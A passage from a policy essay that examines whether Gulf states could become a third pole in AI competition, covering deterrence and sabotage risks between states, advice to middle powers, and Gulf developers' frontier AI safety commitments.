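A third pole would also make misjudgements more likely. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) warns that a state might see a rival stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake it for a bid for superintelligence. Chinese analysts assessing chips in the Gulf would also have to work out whether they served Emirati ministries, OpenAI's customers or an American research project. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to protect their AI projects in ways that look like escalation,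 but an underground data hall built to withstand Iranian drones could look like escalation to Beijing.

With only two powers, the victim of sabotage can usually guess who did it, but with a third it may blame the wrong one. Hendrycks and Khoja reply to a similar objection that deterrence doesn't depend on identifying the attacker, because the sabotage disables the project either way. But a government that wants to retaliate still needs to know who attacked it.

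A Gulf pole would be badly placed to deter anyone, because it would need to threaten American or Chinese AI projects while relying on American interceptors for its own defence. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models, but no Gulf state has that option.

Researchers at RAND, an American think tank, have proposed alternatives that rely less on threats. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) aims to make AI systems resilient enough to discourage conflict without slowing American progress. Placing data centres in several countries could add to that resilience, since losing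 one would matter less. The attacks of 2026 make the Gulf a questionable place for this spare capacity.

### What researchers advise middle powers to do

The research group Forethought expects superintelligence to come from American companies, and it recently advised middle powers to help the United States beat China while the Americans still need them. The advice is aimed at democracies such as Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom, but Abu Dhabi is already doing something similar by providing land and money. If many countries followed this advice, the American lead would grow, and so would the pressure on China to catch up.

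A group whose proposal eva b posted on the forum LessWrong calls this choice the "Vassal's Wager", in which a country allies itself with a superpower and hopes that the winner will respect its sovereignty. The group wants middle powers to sign a binding agreement to prevent superintelligence, starting without the superpowers. The Gulf's data centres and investments in American developers would make it valuable to such a coalition, but it would be an unlikely member because its governments are betting much of their future on more powerful AI.

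Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends national strategies for "sovereign AI", meaning enough control to develop and use the technology in the national interest. Brookings recommends that middle powers concentrate on AI for regulated and critical sectors such as transport, health care and telecommunications, where control and reliability matter more than price. Both strategies would give a country more control over its own affairs, but they would have little effect on the US-China race because neither requires a frontier model. For a Gulf government that mainly fears being cut off, they would be much cheaper than trying to catch up with Anthropic or OpenAI.

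### Safety promises by Gulf developers

If a Gulf developer did reach the frontier, other countries would want to know how it handles dangerous capabilities. Two Emirati organisations made formal promises early. G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute were among the 16 signatories of the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The commitments are voluntary. According to the law firm Freshfields, each signatory agreed to:

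- publish a safety framework with thresholds for intolerable risk, before a summit in France in early 2025;
- refuse to develop or deploy a model if its safeguards could not keep risks below those thresholds;
- be open about how it carried out the commitments.

G42 met the publication deadline by releasing its framework on February 6, 2025, before some much larger companies published theirs. It also announced a board to oversee compliance and promised independent audits (G42, 2025). According to G42's summary, it wrote the framework with SaferAI and METR, two organisations that specialise in assessing AI risks. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the framework beside the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

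Publishing a document is the easiest of the promises to keep. Outsiders can judge the others only from audit results or from what G42 does when a model approaches one of its thresholds. A developer gives up little by promising to stop while its models are well behind the frontier, so G42's good record so far is weak evidence of how it would act in a close race. The Technology Innovation Institute's record is less clear, but the question is less urgent because its recent Falcon models are small.

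The larger gap is that neither MBZUAI, which trained the Gulf's most capable model, nor Humain, which leads the Saudi effort, signed the Seoul commitments. No Gulf company signed the White House accord of September 2026 either. G42's framework may cover its joint work with MBZUAI, but the university decides for itself what to publish.

That decision is unusually important for a laboratory that releases everything. A company that sells access to a model can withdraw it after discovering a danger, but MBZUAI can't recall K2 Horizon from the people who have downloaded it, so it would have to test for dangerous capabilities before release. The extra risk from a model that trails freely available Chinese ones is probably small. If MBZUAI caught up with the leaders and kept publishing its models, its safety testing would matter to every country, including those that had signed an agreement to slow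 down.
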